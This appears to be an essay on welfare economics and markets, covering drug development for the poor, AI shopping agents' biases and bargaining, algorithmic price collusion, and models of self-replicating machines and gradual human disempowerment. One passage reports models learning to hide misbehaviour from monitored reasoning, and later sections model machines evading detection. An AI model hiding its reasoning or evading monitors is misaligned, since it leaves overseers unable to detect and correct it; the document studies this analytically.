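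Unequal incomes affect which products get developed, even when a sale harms no one else. Suppose Ann earns 100,000 a year and Ben earns 1,000. A laboratory can develop either a face cream for Ann or a medicine for Ben, and each would cost 80 to supply. Ann would pay up to 500 for the cream, or 0.5% of her income. Ben would pay up to 100 for the medicine, or 10% of his. If a given percentage of income matters equally to both, the medicine would do Ben about 20 times as much good as the cream would do Ann. But the laboratory can make a profit of 420 on the cream and only 20 on the medicine, so it develops the cream.

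Ann and Ben both know exactly what is good for them, and neither harms the other. The result is also Pareto efficient, because switching to the medicine would make Ann worse off. The first welfare theorem does not show which product would be better, because it does not compare one person's gain with another's. Comparing them requires a judgement from outside the market. People may dispute the factor of 20, but few would say that a dollar matters as much to Ann as to Ben.

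Drug development has produced few treatments for neglected diseases, most of whose victims are poor. Trouiller and colleagues (2002) found that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Pedrique and colleagues (2013) found that four of 336 new chemical compounds were for neglected diseases between 2000 and 2011.

The science may be harder for some of these diseases, but market size matters too. As the American baby boomers aged, the number of potential customers for different kinds of medicine changed. Acemoglu and Linn (2004) found that when an age group grew, companies introduced many more drugs for the conditions common at that age. This suggests that companies would develop more drugs for poor countries if patients there had more to spend.

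Purchasing power can determine whether companies keep making an existing drug. Eflornithine cures a form of sleeping sickness, an African disease that is usually fatal without treatment, but its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because patients could not pay enough. In 2000 other companies began selling it in the United States as a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair. Supply for sleeping sickness resumed in 2001, after pressure from the charity Médecins Sans Frontières and the World Health Organization.

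### Giving people money instead of changing prices

Economists often reply that the problem in the example is Ben's income, and that governments should fix it by giving him money. Suppose a government moves 5,000 a year from Ann to Ben. Ben now has 6,000 and would pay up to 600 for the medicine. Ann has 95,000 and would pay up to 475 for the cream. The laboratory develops the medicine, without any official having to decide what Ben needs. Capping the medicine's price at 50 would not have helped him, because nobody would supply it at a loss.

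The second welfare theorem supports this reply. Under somewhat stricter conditions than the first theorem requires, a government can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. The theorem assumes that these taxes do not change how people behave, but Ann may work less or move abroad if the government taxes her more.

Experiments suggest that markets respond when poor people have more money. Egger and colleagues (2022) studied a programme that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya, in villages chosen at random. Recipients spent more, and so did neighbours who received nothing, as local businesses earned more. Prices hardly rose, so sellers seem to have met the new demand mostly by supplying more.

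Redistributing enough money to change which drugs companies develop is much harder. Governments spend most tax revenue at home, and the people who need a medicine for sleeping sickness live mainly in countries with few rich people to tax. Donors can instead promise to buy a particular product. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and over the next decade more than 150 million children received them. Companies still compete to supply the vaccine under this arrangement, but donors rather than patients choose which disease to target.

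### Goods that became cheap

Defenders of markets also point out that firms can make large profits by selling to people of modest means. Each poor customer has little to spend, but there are many of them, and a firm that finds a cheap way to make something can serve millions. Schumpeter wrote that capitalism's achievement was to bring silk stockings within reach of factory girls, not to provide more of them for queens. Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1908 and less than $300 by the mid-1920s.

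Mobile phones followed the same path and reached people with very low incomes. Robert Jensen (2007) studied fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala. They used to land their catch without knowing whether anyone at the port would buy it, and sometimes had to throw it away. Once they could call ahead, the waste almost disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8%, and the price consumers paid fell by about 4%.

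These gains are largest for products that rich people want too. Drug companies developed treatments for HIV partly because the disease also affected patients in rich countries. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000 in 2000, but competition between makers of generic drugs, together with money from donors, brought the price in poor countries down to about $75 by the late 2010s. Sleeping sickness, by contrast, had no rich patients to pay for the initial research.

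Even within a rich country, firms direct new products towards the customers whose spending is growing. Jaravel (2019) studied American shops between 2004 and 2015, when high earners' incomes grew fastest. Firms introduced more new products in the categories that high earners bought, and the added competition held down the prices of existing products in those categories. After adjusting for quality and new products, annual inflation was about two thirds of a percentage point lower for high-income households than for low-income ones.

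## When AI agents do the buying

When people shop without an AI agent, they usually choose products for themselves or for someone they know. A shopping agent, an AI system that searches, compares, negotiates or pays on someone's behalf, separates choosing a product from using it. The person states a goal, such as a quiet dishwasher for under $600, and the agent chooses. Which dishwasher sells then depends on the agent's estimate of its value, but the person's welfare still depends on how valuable it actually is to them.

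Buying through an AI agent can go wrong in two ways. The person may ask for the wrong thing, just as people choose the wrong thing when they shop for themselves, or the agent may choose badly given the request. No request mentions everything a person cares about, so the agent has to fill in the rest, and its training largely determines how.

### Agents in use at the end of 2026

Meta released its agent, Muse, in September 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within about six weeks. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200.

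In November, OpenAI gave its agents, called dots, a way to pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. In December, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers worldwide on its cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot notices that a television now costs $300 less than the user paid a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and requests a refund once the user agrees.

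For now, people approve what these agents buy. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users see the items and the total before confirming with a face or fingerprint scan, but that OpenAI expects them to delegate more over time. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta executives acknowledged that people who must approve every small action may start doing so by reflex. Muse therefore asks only about more sensitive actions, including purchases.

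Muse is free for most uses, and Meta plans to charge sellers a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases for now, according to *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026). OpenAI charged merchants a small fee for a checkout feature in 2025, and said in a statement quoted by LatestLY that the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed.

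### What agents could repair

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that using a market takes time and money, because people have to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if AI agents greatly reduce the time and money these tasks take. An agent can read every clause of a contract, compare hundreds of sellers, and repeat this work when prices change.

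AI agents could fix several problems that weaken consumer choice. An agent could add a hotel's parking fee to the room price before comparing hotels. It could transfer a small business's records from its old accounting software to a better product, so the old supplier could no longer keep the customer just because switching is difficult. It could find a new factory that few customers have heard of, or keep to a spending limit its owner set in a calmer moment. Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, since automated inquiries may overwhelm sellers, who may also make their prices harder to compare. They leave the net effect on welfare open.

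Better information can also work against buyers. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models customers who check whether a seller suits them before they buy. In the model, making each check easier left customers better off in the long run, but letting them learn more before buying could weaken price competition.

Suppose two caterers each have costs of 6 per customer. Each suits half of all customers, who value the right caterer at 20 and the wrong one at 10. If customers can't tell which caterer suits them, they value either at 15 on average. Competition pushes the price down to 6, so each customer gains 9. If AI agents can find out in advance, the right caterer can charge 16 even when the other sells at cost, so each customer gains at most 4. The total gain per customer rises from 9 to 14 because everyone gets the right caterer,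 but the caterers' share rises by more, from 0 to at least 10.

### When agents make the same mistake

Agents will make mistakes, and the harm to the market depends on whether those mistakes cancel out. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two effects in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). An agent that buys the wrong thing leaves its owner worse off, just as the owner's own mistake would. When many agents err, prices may also stop reflecting what people want. They point out that this second effect disappears if each buyer is too small to move prices and the agents' errors are independent and average zero.

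Suppose that each of *N* agents misjudges a product's worth by an error with standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The average error across all the agents then has a standard deviation of

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

Suppose a million agents make individual errors with a standard deviation of $10. If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average is typically off by about one cent. If all the agents make the same error, the average is off by that amount, typically $10. With a correlation of 0.25, the average is still typically off by $5, and adding more agents hardly reduces this.

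Independent mistakes can do little harm to a market. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder had computer programs bid at random. As long as a rule stopped the programs from trading at a loss, the market was nearly as efficient as one with human traders.

When millions of people buy through copies of the same AI model, their mistakes are correlated, because the copies tend to misjudge a product in the same direction. These errors will not average zero if sellers learn which features the model favors and design products around them. The agents' purchases can also shift together. If a software update makes ten million agents switch to another brand, the effect on the market is like that of one enormous customer switching, so the agents can't be treated as many small buyers.

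Human markets never met Hadfield and Koh's condition exactly, because people share biases too. Agents that remember their owners' preferences will also differ more than identical copies would. But people differ in habits and knowledge as well as taste, and those differences will matter less if most people rely on the same two or three models.

A shared mistake can even help buyers. Suppose a lone seller's product costs 6 to make, and half the customers value it at 12 and half at 8. The seller earns most by charging 12, so only half the customers buy it, and they gain nothing. Now suppose that agents undervalue the product and none will pay more than 9. The seller earns more by selling to everyone at 8 than to half of them at 9, and the customers who value the product at 12 gain 4 each. Hadfield and Koh cite Dai and Koh (2024), who show that distortions in agents' choices can lower prices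 enough to leave consumers better off overall. But this depends on agents undervaluing products, and a seller who tries to influence them will want them to overvalue its product.

### What shopping agents pick

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a mock online shop. Each page showed two rows of four real Amazon listings for products such as staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. The researchers told the agent to pick something that would suit a typical person. They made 500 versions of the page for each kind of product, randomly changing the positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews to measure the effect of each.

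The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures in the top row follow from the researchers' estimates.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
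| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |

The agents tended to choose cheaper and better-rated products and avoid advertised ones. But they also favoured certain positions on the page, even though the researchers had assigned positions at random, so a product's position was unrelated to its quality. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Human shoppers also favour the top of a page, but the experiment had no human group, so it can't show whose bias is larger.

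The models' choices also differed. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. A seller could therefore lose customers overnight even if its product, its price and its customers' needs stayed the same.

Allouah and colleagues then had a second AI rewrite the description of one product in each category, telling it not to invent features. Three quarters of the rewrites had no detectable effect. But the product's share rose on average by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, and one phone cover gained 23.6 points. The products were unchanged, so sellers can compete for agents by wording alone, as they do for people.

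Newer models avoid some of the simplest mistakes. When one of eight otherwise identical listings was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o missed it 25% of the time. The later GPT-4.1 missed small discounts about 9% of the time. Today's agents run on much stronger models, so they probably miss even fewer. There is less reason to expect the bias toward certain positions on the page to fade, because users who get a decent product have no reason to complain about where it was listed.

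Agents that negotiate with sellers may have a different bias. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market of 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when search worked perfectly, but did worse as the market grew. All the models tended to take the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A market full of such buyers would select for speed, although buying agents in the *Toolflation* experiments usually kept choosing capable tools.

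### Bargaining through agents

Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let customers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what might happen when one side has the better model. Nine models bargained over real cars, electronics and property. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

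When both sides used a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, the average price was about $1.4 million, which means property dominates the average. Buyers who used a weaker model against the same seller paid 1% to 2% more, which is up to about $30,000 on a deal of that size. Sellers who used a weaker model took in 7% to 14% less. A business that sells thousands of items has more reason to pay for the best model than a customer who buys one, so the customer will often have the weaker agent.

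Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above its budget in 11.8% of cases, while the strongest models did so in less than 3%. Agents with generous budgets bargained less, although they were told to get the lowest price. Some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may rarely make such mistakes. But even as both sides' models improve, one side can still have a better model than the other.

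A buyer can lose even when the agent follows instructions. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had agents shop for headphones on behalf of invented consumers whose maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. Some agents received only a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who takes long flights. Others received a budget and an order to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and guessed the consumer's maximum price.

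Across 720 conversations, guesses of the consumer's maximum price rose by about $1.00 for each extra dollar of the actual maximum when the agent had a description of the consumer, but by only $0.21 when it had a secret budget. Removing every mention of the consumer's job and lifestyle from the conversations made little difference, because the agents had revealed the maximum by how they shopped, for instance by which features they asked about. A seller who can guess what someone would pay can charge almost that much. An agent that knows someone well can therefore find a more suitable product but may also pay more for it.

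### Algorithms that keep prices high

Sellers' algorithms can also keep prices up without any agreement between people. Hadfield and Koh review experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not message each other, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a rival's price cut with a period of low prices. Fish and colleagues (2024) found that language models did something similar, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

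Fast reactions help explain why this works. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 9 a day until its rival responds, and then both earn 2 a day. If the rival takes a week to notice, the price cut brings in an extra 28, which makes up for about nine days of low prices. If the rival's software notices within an hour, the extra is only about 0.17, and 80 minutes of low prices cancel it. Shopping agents make a price cut more tempting because they find the cheaper seller immediately, but that does little good if every rival matches the cut just as fast.

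Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose at stations that adopted it, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only after both had adopted the software. This suggests that competition weakened, because stations without competitors should have gained too if the software had merely helped managers set better prices.

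Abada and Lambin (2023) suggest that the programs may sometimes charge high prices because they have tried too few low ones to learn that undercutting is profitable, rather than because they are colluding in the usual sense. Forcing them to experiment more brought prices down. The explanation matters less to customers than the result, because even a perfect shopping agent cannot choose a cheaper seller if there isn't one.

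### A rental market in which sellers respond

Most tests of buying agents leave out how sellers adapt over time. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, October 2026) simulated a car rental market in which language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental companies. Renters had errands to run by car, and anyone who couldn't rent one paid $120 for taxis.

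The companies charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80 to provide. They made up the difference with two charges buried in a twenty-clause contract. Renters paid up to $15 if they returned the car without a nearly full tank, and up to $12 for an add-on unless they canceled it online before a deadline. An assistant could cancel the add-on but could not fill the tank.

Huang and Xiao first let each market run without assistants. They then copied each market, gave half the renters in some copies an assistant, and compared the results. Companies could change their prices and fees, move the fees to a less visible part of the contract, or make the add-on harder to cancel. One renter in ten had no assistant in any copy, so the researchers could measure the effect on bystanders.

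The assistants helped mainly by acting. Without an assistant, renters read the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. With an assistant that could cancel it for them, 97% of cancellations were on time. With one that only gave advice, 93% were.

Across 30 simulated markets, renters with assistants were $13.30 better off on the first day. The companies then cut their fees but raised the daily rate by $4.40, recovering about 55% of the fee revenue they had lost. In the last third of the simulation, the renters were still $8.70 a day better off. Lower bills accounted for $5.00 of this, and the other $3.70 came from getting a car more often, since without an assistant these renters failed to get one on almost 15% of days.

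Huang and Xiao detected no resulting extra cost for renters without assistants. In their main simulation, these renters paid an extra $0.38 a day, with a margin of error of $0.94 either way. In the hidden-fee model, the basic price rises when fewer people pay the fee, and a version of the market that used fixed rules instead of language models predicted an extra cost for them of $3.60 a day.

That finding is less secure than the savings. The first ten markets alone showed a burden of $1.71, just outside the margin of error, which disappeared when Huang and Xiao added twenty more. The paper's discussion of its limits still describes those twenty as unfinished, although its results include them. The sellers' behaviour also mattered greatly. With a different language model in every role, unassisted renters saved $4.70 a day. When language-model sellers faced simple simulated renters who did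 not read the terms, the sellers kept their fees and unassisted renters paid about $5.60 more, though this estimate is very uncertain.

Real customers are more like the renters who did not read the terms. Studies that tracked shoppers online found that between 0.1% and 1% opened the licence terms. People who need a car are also less likely than a language model to spend the day without finishing a booking, so the $3.70 may not apply to real customers. Prices were still changing when the simulation ended. The experiment gives us good reason to expect sellers to take back part of what assistants save, but we cannot tell from it how much they will take back or whether people without assistants will be harmed.

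It also shows how a seller can keep an assistant from helping. When a company accepted cancellations only by phone, renters with an assistant cancelled in time on just 13% of rentals. Requiring every contract to allow online cancellation might therefore help renters more than a better assistant would.

### Who is doing the selecting?

The person still sets the agent's goal, but only the part they think to mention. A more precise request gives them more control. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to put price first, the agents became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the shop's own labels. When the request is vague, the choice depends heavily on which model is used, as it did with the fitness watch.

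The seller may pay for the agent, which gives its provider interests that differ from the user's. Suppose a provider takes 5% of each sale. It earns $30 if the user buys a $600 dishwasher, $22.50 if the user buys an equally good one for $450, and nothing if the agent finds a local mechanic who fixes the old machine for $80 in cash. If the developer keeps whichever version of the agent brings in more revenue, a tendency to recommend expensive products can spread from one version to the next without anyone instructing the agent to favor them, just as a tendency to flatter users can.

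However, a subscription gives the provider a reason to please the user, and a user who feels cheated can switch to another agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that Muse does not share conversations with Meta's advertising systems. That promise protects users' privacy, but it doesn't cover how Muse ranks sellers who pay a fee.

These forces work only as far as someone can check what the agent does. An approval screen shows the product the agent chose, but not necessarily any better ones it passed over. Muse keeps a full record of its actions, but people who delegate their shopping to save time will probably not read it. Free returns, which Muse offers on eligible purchases, help only with faults the owner notices.

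An agent's bias towards certain sellers would show up only over many purchases. An outsider could detect it by giving the agent the same products thousands of times in random order, as Allouah and colleagues did. They propose that developers or independent evaluators publish such results for each new model. Without these results, people can choose between agents by convenience and whether the parcels arrive. An agent that makes its owners overpay by 3% on every purchase could then become the most popular.

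## Markets in which machines are the main customers

Machine demand consists of purchases made to build or run machines, not to supply anything a person consumes. It doesn't include a shopping agent's purchase of a dishwasher for a household, because even if the agent picks the wrong one, a person will still use it.

Whether demand is human or machine depends on whom the purchase ultimately serves. When an AI agent orders insulin for its owner, the demand is human, but when a human manager orders steel for robots that will only dig ore for more robots, it is machine demand. A bakery's purchase of an oven is also human demand, because people buy the bread. Most business purchases today lead back to a household in this way, and Mises relied on such chains when he argued that consumers' orders reach all the way to the mine.

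A single sale raises welfare by *v* − *c* − *x*, where *v* is what the product is really worth to a person, *c* is the cost of production, and *x* is any harm to others. If a robot only helps to build other robots, *v* is zero, and each sale lowers welfare by *c* + *x*. The seller still earns the price minus the cost, *p* − *c*, so the robot maker can grow just as a baker can.

### Robots for steel and steel for robots

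Scott Alexander described such an economy in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because each replacement is profitable. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and no longer into cars for people.

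In his simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. Suppose a robot digs enough ore for 10 tons of steel before it wears out, and a new robot takes 8 tons to build. A hundred robots then yield 1,000 tons of steel, enough to build 125 robots, so the loop grows by 25% each round without any outside customers. If a robot took 12 tons, the loop would shrink unless someone outside it kept paying.

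Alexander doubted that this would happen on a large scale. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve someone. Nobody wants a closed loop of companies that only trade steel and robots with each other, so one could arise only by accident or if a rich eccentric paid for it. He also suggested that people would always be "the stockholders of last resort", because every company's chain of owners eventually leads back to a human investor.

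His argument from history explains why such loops would be rare at first but not why they would stay small. A loop that produces a surplus can grow without anyone wanting it to. Alexander also saw that long supply chains could drift away from human purposes. If each of a hundred layers of companies spent 1% of its effort on something the layer below had no use for, only about 37% of the effort at the far end would still serve people.

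### What markets have needed people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets have served people partly because markets depended on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and by the paper's figures about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Most of a café's customers have money to spend because some other business needs their work. People also influence firms deliberately, through boycotts and strikes, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more and is easy to overlook because no one has seen an economy without it.

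Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. An AI system that can do nearly all mental work would leave them fewer jobs to move to. Firms would have strong reasons to use it, since they can copy a trained system for the cost of the computers, while a human expert takes years to train, and employing one means paying payroll taxes and following safety rules. People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which would make the replacement more complete.

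Kulveit and colleagues show a simulation, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. While some tasks still need people, cheaper machines make those tasks more valuable, just as cheap bricks raise demand for bricklayers. Once machines can do the last tasks, an employer will pay a worker no more than a machine would cost for the same job.

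Markets that mainly serve machines could lead to relative or absolute disempowerment of people. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while a growing share of the economy serves machines. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because machines compete with them for land, energy and materials. For example, if a household without wages can pay 8 cents for a unit of electricity to heat its home and a robot factory can profitably pay 12, the factory gets the electricity.

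*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. Even with that progress, the argument has a gap, because income that no longer goes to workers goes to whoever owns the machines, and if the owners are people, they may spend it on themselves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live on investments or government payments. A stronger case against markets would therefore have to show that people could lose out even if they owned everything.

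### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which people own all the firms and electricity and control how much electricity each machine gets. Each machine uses its electricity to make consumption goods and copies of itself, and its software sets how many copies it makes before it starts making goods. People cannot change the software, and every copy inherits it. Machines last one generation. Breeders judge domestication by control over reproduction, and by that test these machines are only partly domesticated.

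Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets *e* units produces

4*e*/(1 + *e*)

units of output. People do best with 100 machines. Each gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output, a copy to replace itself and one unit of goods, so people consume 100. With more machines, each would get less electricity, and more of the output would go on replacements. At 300 machines, each could only just replace itself, and people would consume nothing.

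An efficient machine in this economy makes exactly one copy. If a copying error produces a mutant whose software makes 1.05 copies and leaves 0.95 units for goods, what happens next depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can read each machine's software, they can refuse to pay for mutant copies:

| With one unit of electricity | Efficient machine | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Copies made | 1 | 1.05 |
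| Goods made | 1 | 0.95 |
| Price of each copy | 1 | 0 |
| Income from copies and goods | 2 | 0.95 |
| Cost of the machine | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of electricity | 1 | 1 |
| Owner's profit | 0 | −0.05 |

Even a free mutant loses money, so no owner supplies it with electricity, and it dies out. Prices protect people here, as defenders of markets would hope. Transparency makes this protection possible but does not guarantee it. If mutant copies sold for 1, like any others, a mutant would bring in 2 and firms would run it as readily as an efficient machine.

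If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, every machine sells at the same price and gets the same electricity. Mutants then multiply by 1.05 each generation, while efficient machines only replace themselves. Starting from one in a million, mutants number about 131 in a million after 100 generations and make up half of all machines after about 283. Scrapping surplus machines at random does not stop this, because it removes the same proportion of each kind. Mutants that make 1.10 copies per generation can later displace those that make 1.05.

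The only stable outcome has 300 machines, which make only copies of themselves. Electricity and machines both have a price of zero, so the economy is worth nothing to the people who own all of it. Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem.

### Why a very precise signal is not enough

Most real cases lie between these extremes, since buyers can observe how a machine performs without fully understanding its software. In the third version of the model, buyers observe how many copies a machine made, but with some random error. Ely and Szentes prove that with any error, however small, humans still consume nothing in the only stable outcome.

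The proof works even if people react as harshly as possible to a suspicious reading. Suppose the error is never larger than 0.1, and large errors are rarer than small ones. Efficient machines then give readings between 0.9 and 1.1, and people scrap all the copies made by any machine with a reading outside that range. A mutant that makes 1 + ε copies gets caught only if its error falls within ε of the upper limit, where errors are rarest. If the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at ±*a*, the chance of being caught is ε²/(2*a*²), and the expected number of surviving copies is

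(1 + ε)(1 − ε²/(2*a*²)).

With *a* = 0.1, a mutant with 5% extra copies is caught 12.5% of the time. On average, 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 copies survive, so it dies out. A mutant with 1% extra copies is caught only 0.5% of the time, so on average 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies survive and it spreads. Halving the size of a mutation halves its advantage but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter, so the advantage of a small enough mutation always outweighs the risk.

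Better monitoring does greatly slow the process. The fastest mutant in this example makes about 1% extra copies and needs roughly 2,800 generations to grow a millionfold relative to the efficient machines. If the signal were ten times as precise, the fastest mutant would need about 276,000. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, put one generation of AI, from training to deployment, at three months to a year. At that rate, 2,800 generations would take at least 700 years, whereas mutants that buyers could not detect might make up half of all machines within about 70 years. The theorem identifies the stable outcome but not how long the economy would take to reach it. People might have centuries to notice that they were getting fewer goods from the same electricity.

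### How much depends on the assumptions

The result holds only if the likelihood of an error falls smoothly to zero. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, a mutant with 1% extra copies would be caught 5% of the time. It would leave only 0.96 surviving copies on average and so die out, as would smaller mutants.

People could also create a sharp limit by accepting some false alarms. In the example with fading errors, suppose a regulator scraps the copies of every machine with a reading above 1.09. This catches about one efficient machine in 200 by mistake. It also catches 2% of the mutants that make 1% more copies than normal, so these mutants leave an average of 0.990 surviving copies each, compared with 0.995 for efficient machines. Every mutant that makes more copies than normal now becomes rarer relative to efficient machines.

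Buyers would not do this on their own. If one machine in a million is a mutant of this kind, only about four in a million of those with readings above 1.09 are mutants, so a firm that refused to buy them would be turning away almost all good machines. Each purchase carries almost no risk, but together the purchases let the mutants spread. This supports the kind of rule discussed earlier, under which someone other than the buyer pays for the checking.

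The bleak outcome also depends on people having lost the ability to write software. For it to last, they must be unable to edit a machine, build a clean one, or recognise one they have built. Otherwise, an engineer could build one efficient machine, keep track of it, and give it plenty of electricity, which is free in the economy of 300 machines. The engineer would get nearly three units of goods from it every generation, while nobody else had any goods, and competitors would copy the machine. AI companies today can retrain or withdraw a model, and they do not let it install itself on every new computer.

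The economist Tyler Cowen suggested three changes to an earlier draft of the model in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. The first was to drop constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. Rising costs would then limit the number of machines by making it harder for them to keep reproducing, but mutants could still displace efficient machines within that limit. The model's fixed supply of electricity already limits the number of machines, and it does not protect people.

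Cowen also proposed richer contracts between people and machines, since the only strategy he found for people in the draft was to destroy a mutant when they detected it. A contract might reward a machine for the goods it makes. That could work for AI agents that respond to rewards, but the machines in the model have fixed software and nothing to gain from a reward. Finally, he suggested considering mutants that reproduce at the expense of other kinds of machine instead of at people's expense. If machines mostly displaced one another, people might keep their goods, although nothing in the model ensures that the machines that served people best would win.

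Lo and Zhao study what happens when people can favour the systems that help them. In their model, an AI system either puts all its resources into its own growth or gives up a fraction *c* of them to provide a service to people. In each generation there is a probability *p* of a failure that hits every copy at once, and people then restore some of the copies. They restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. AI systems can also restore themselves, at a rate equal to *k* times what people could provide. Selection then favours systems that help people a fraction of the time equal to

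*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1),

or never if this is below zero, and always if it is above one.

Suppose failures happen in 10% of generations, helping uses 20% of a system's resources, and people identify helpful systems correctly 90% of the time. If AI cannot restore itself, selection favours helping 39% of the time. This falls to 16% if AI can restore itself a fifth as well as people can (*k* = 0.2), and to zero if *k* is above about a third. AI's dependence on people therefore protects people only if they can tell which systems are helping and those systems still need them.

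In the same example, if people reward the systems they judge helpful in normal times as well as after a failure, and the reward adds at least a quarter to a system's usual resources, selection favours helping all the time. This supports the case for consumer choice as long as people are paying and can tell what they are paying for. But checking takes effort and everyone benefits from better systems, so people may leave the checking to others, much as each household under the smoke left the others to pay for a filter.

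Strict penalties can also backfire. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge imperfectly, harsh treatment of systems that look selfish can favour systems that merely look helpful or evade control. They cite an experiment in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide it. The cut-off at 1.09 would fail in the same way if some mutants could influence their own readings.

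### Owners who spend and owners who reinvest

The main reply is that people own the machines. If wages vanish, profits rise, and shareholders will still want food, houses and holidays. Firms will compete for shareholders' spending as they once competed for workers'. In principle this holds even if machines do all the work, because owners can tell them to make whatever they like.

The simplest growth models of a fully automated economy show when that reply works. In an ordinary economy, extra machines earn less and less because there are not enough workers to run them. If machines also do the work, the return on each machine can stay the same however many there are. An owner's wealth then grows at a rate equal to that return multiplied by the share of income the owner reinvests.

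Suppose wealth earns 20% a year. Most owners spend three quarters of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. A few spend only 5% of theirs, so their wealth grows by 19%. If the second group starts with 1% of all wealth, it will own half after about 37 years and 99% after about 73. Over that time, total consumption falls from 74% of income to about 40%, and then to below 6%. Owners invest the rest of their income in more machines. Blume and Easley found the same advantage for patient owners.

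After 37 years, members of the first group consume six times as much as they did at the start, even though the economy increasingly serves reinvestment instead of anyone's wants. Their disempowerment is relative, and many people might gladly accept it. It becomes absolute only if the two groups compete for something that machines cannot make more of, such as land, and the big reinvestors outbid everyone else. Owning some land would protect people, since its rent would rise too.

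The reinvesting owners might be misers, foundations, or companies that never pay a dividend. Alexander imagined a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematics, and thought the charity would matter little because it would own only about 0.1% of the money. But if it reinvests a larger fraction of its income than people do, its share of the money will grow. A tax on very large fortunes, or a rule that funds must pay out part of their income, could prevent this. Ownership by people is therefore not enough without some limit on how much the owners who consume least can accumulate.

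### The falling labour share

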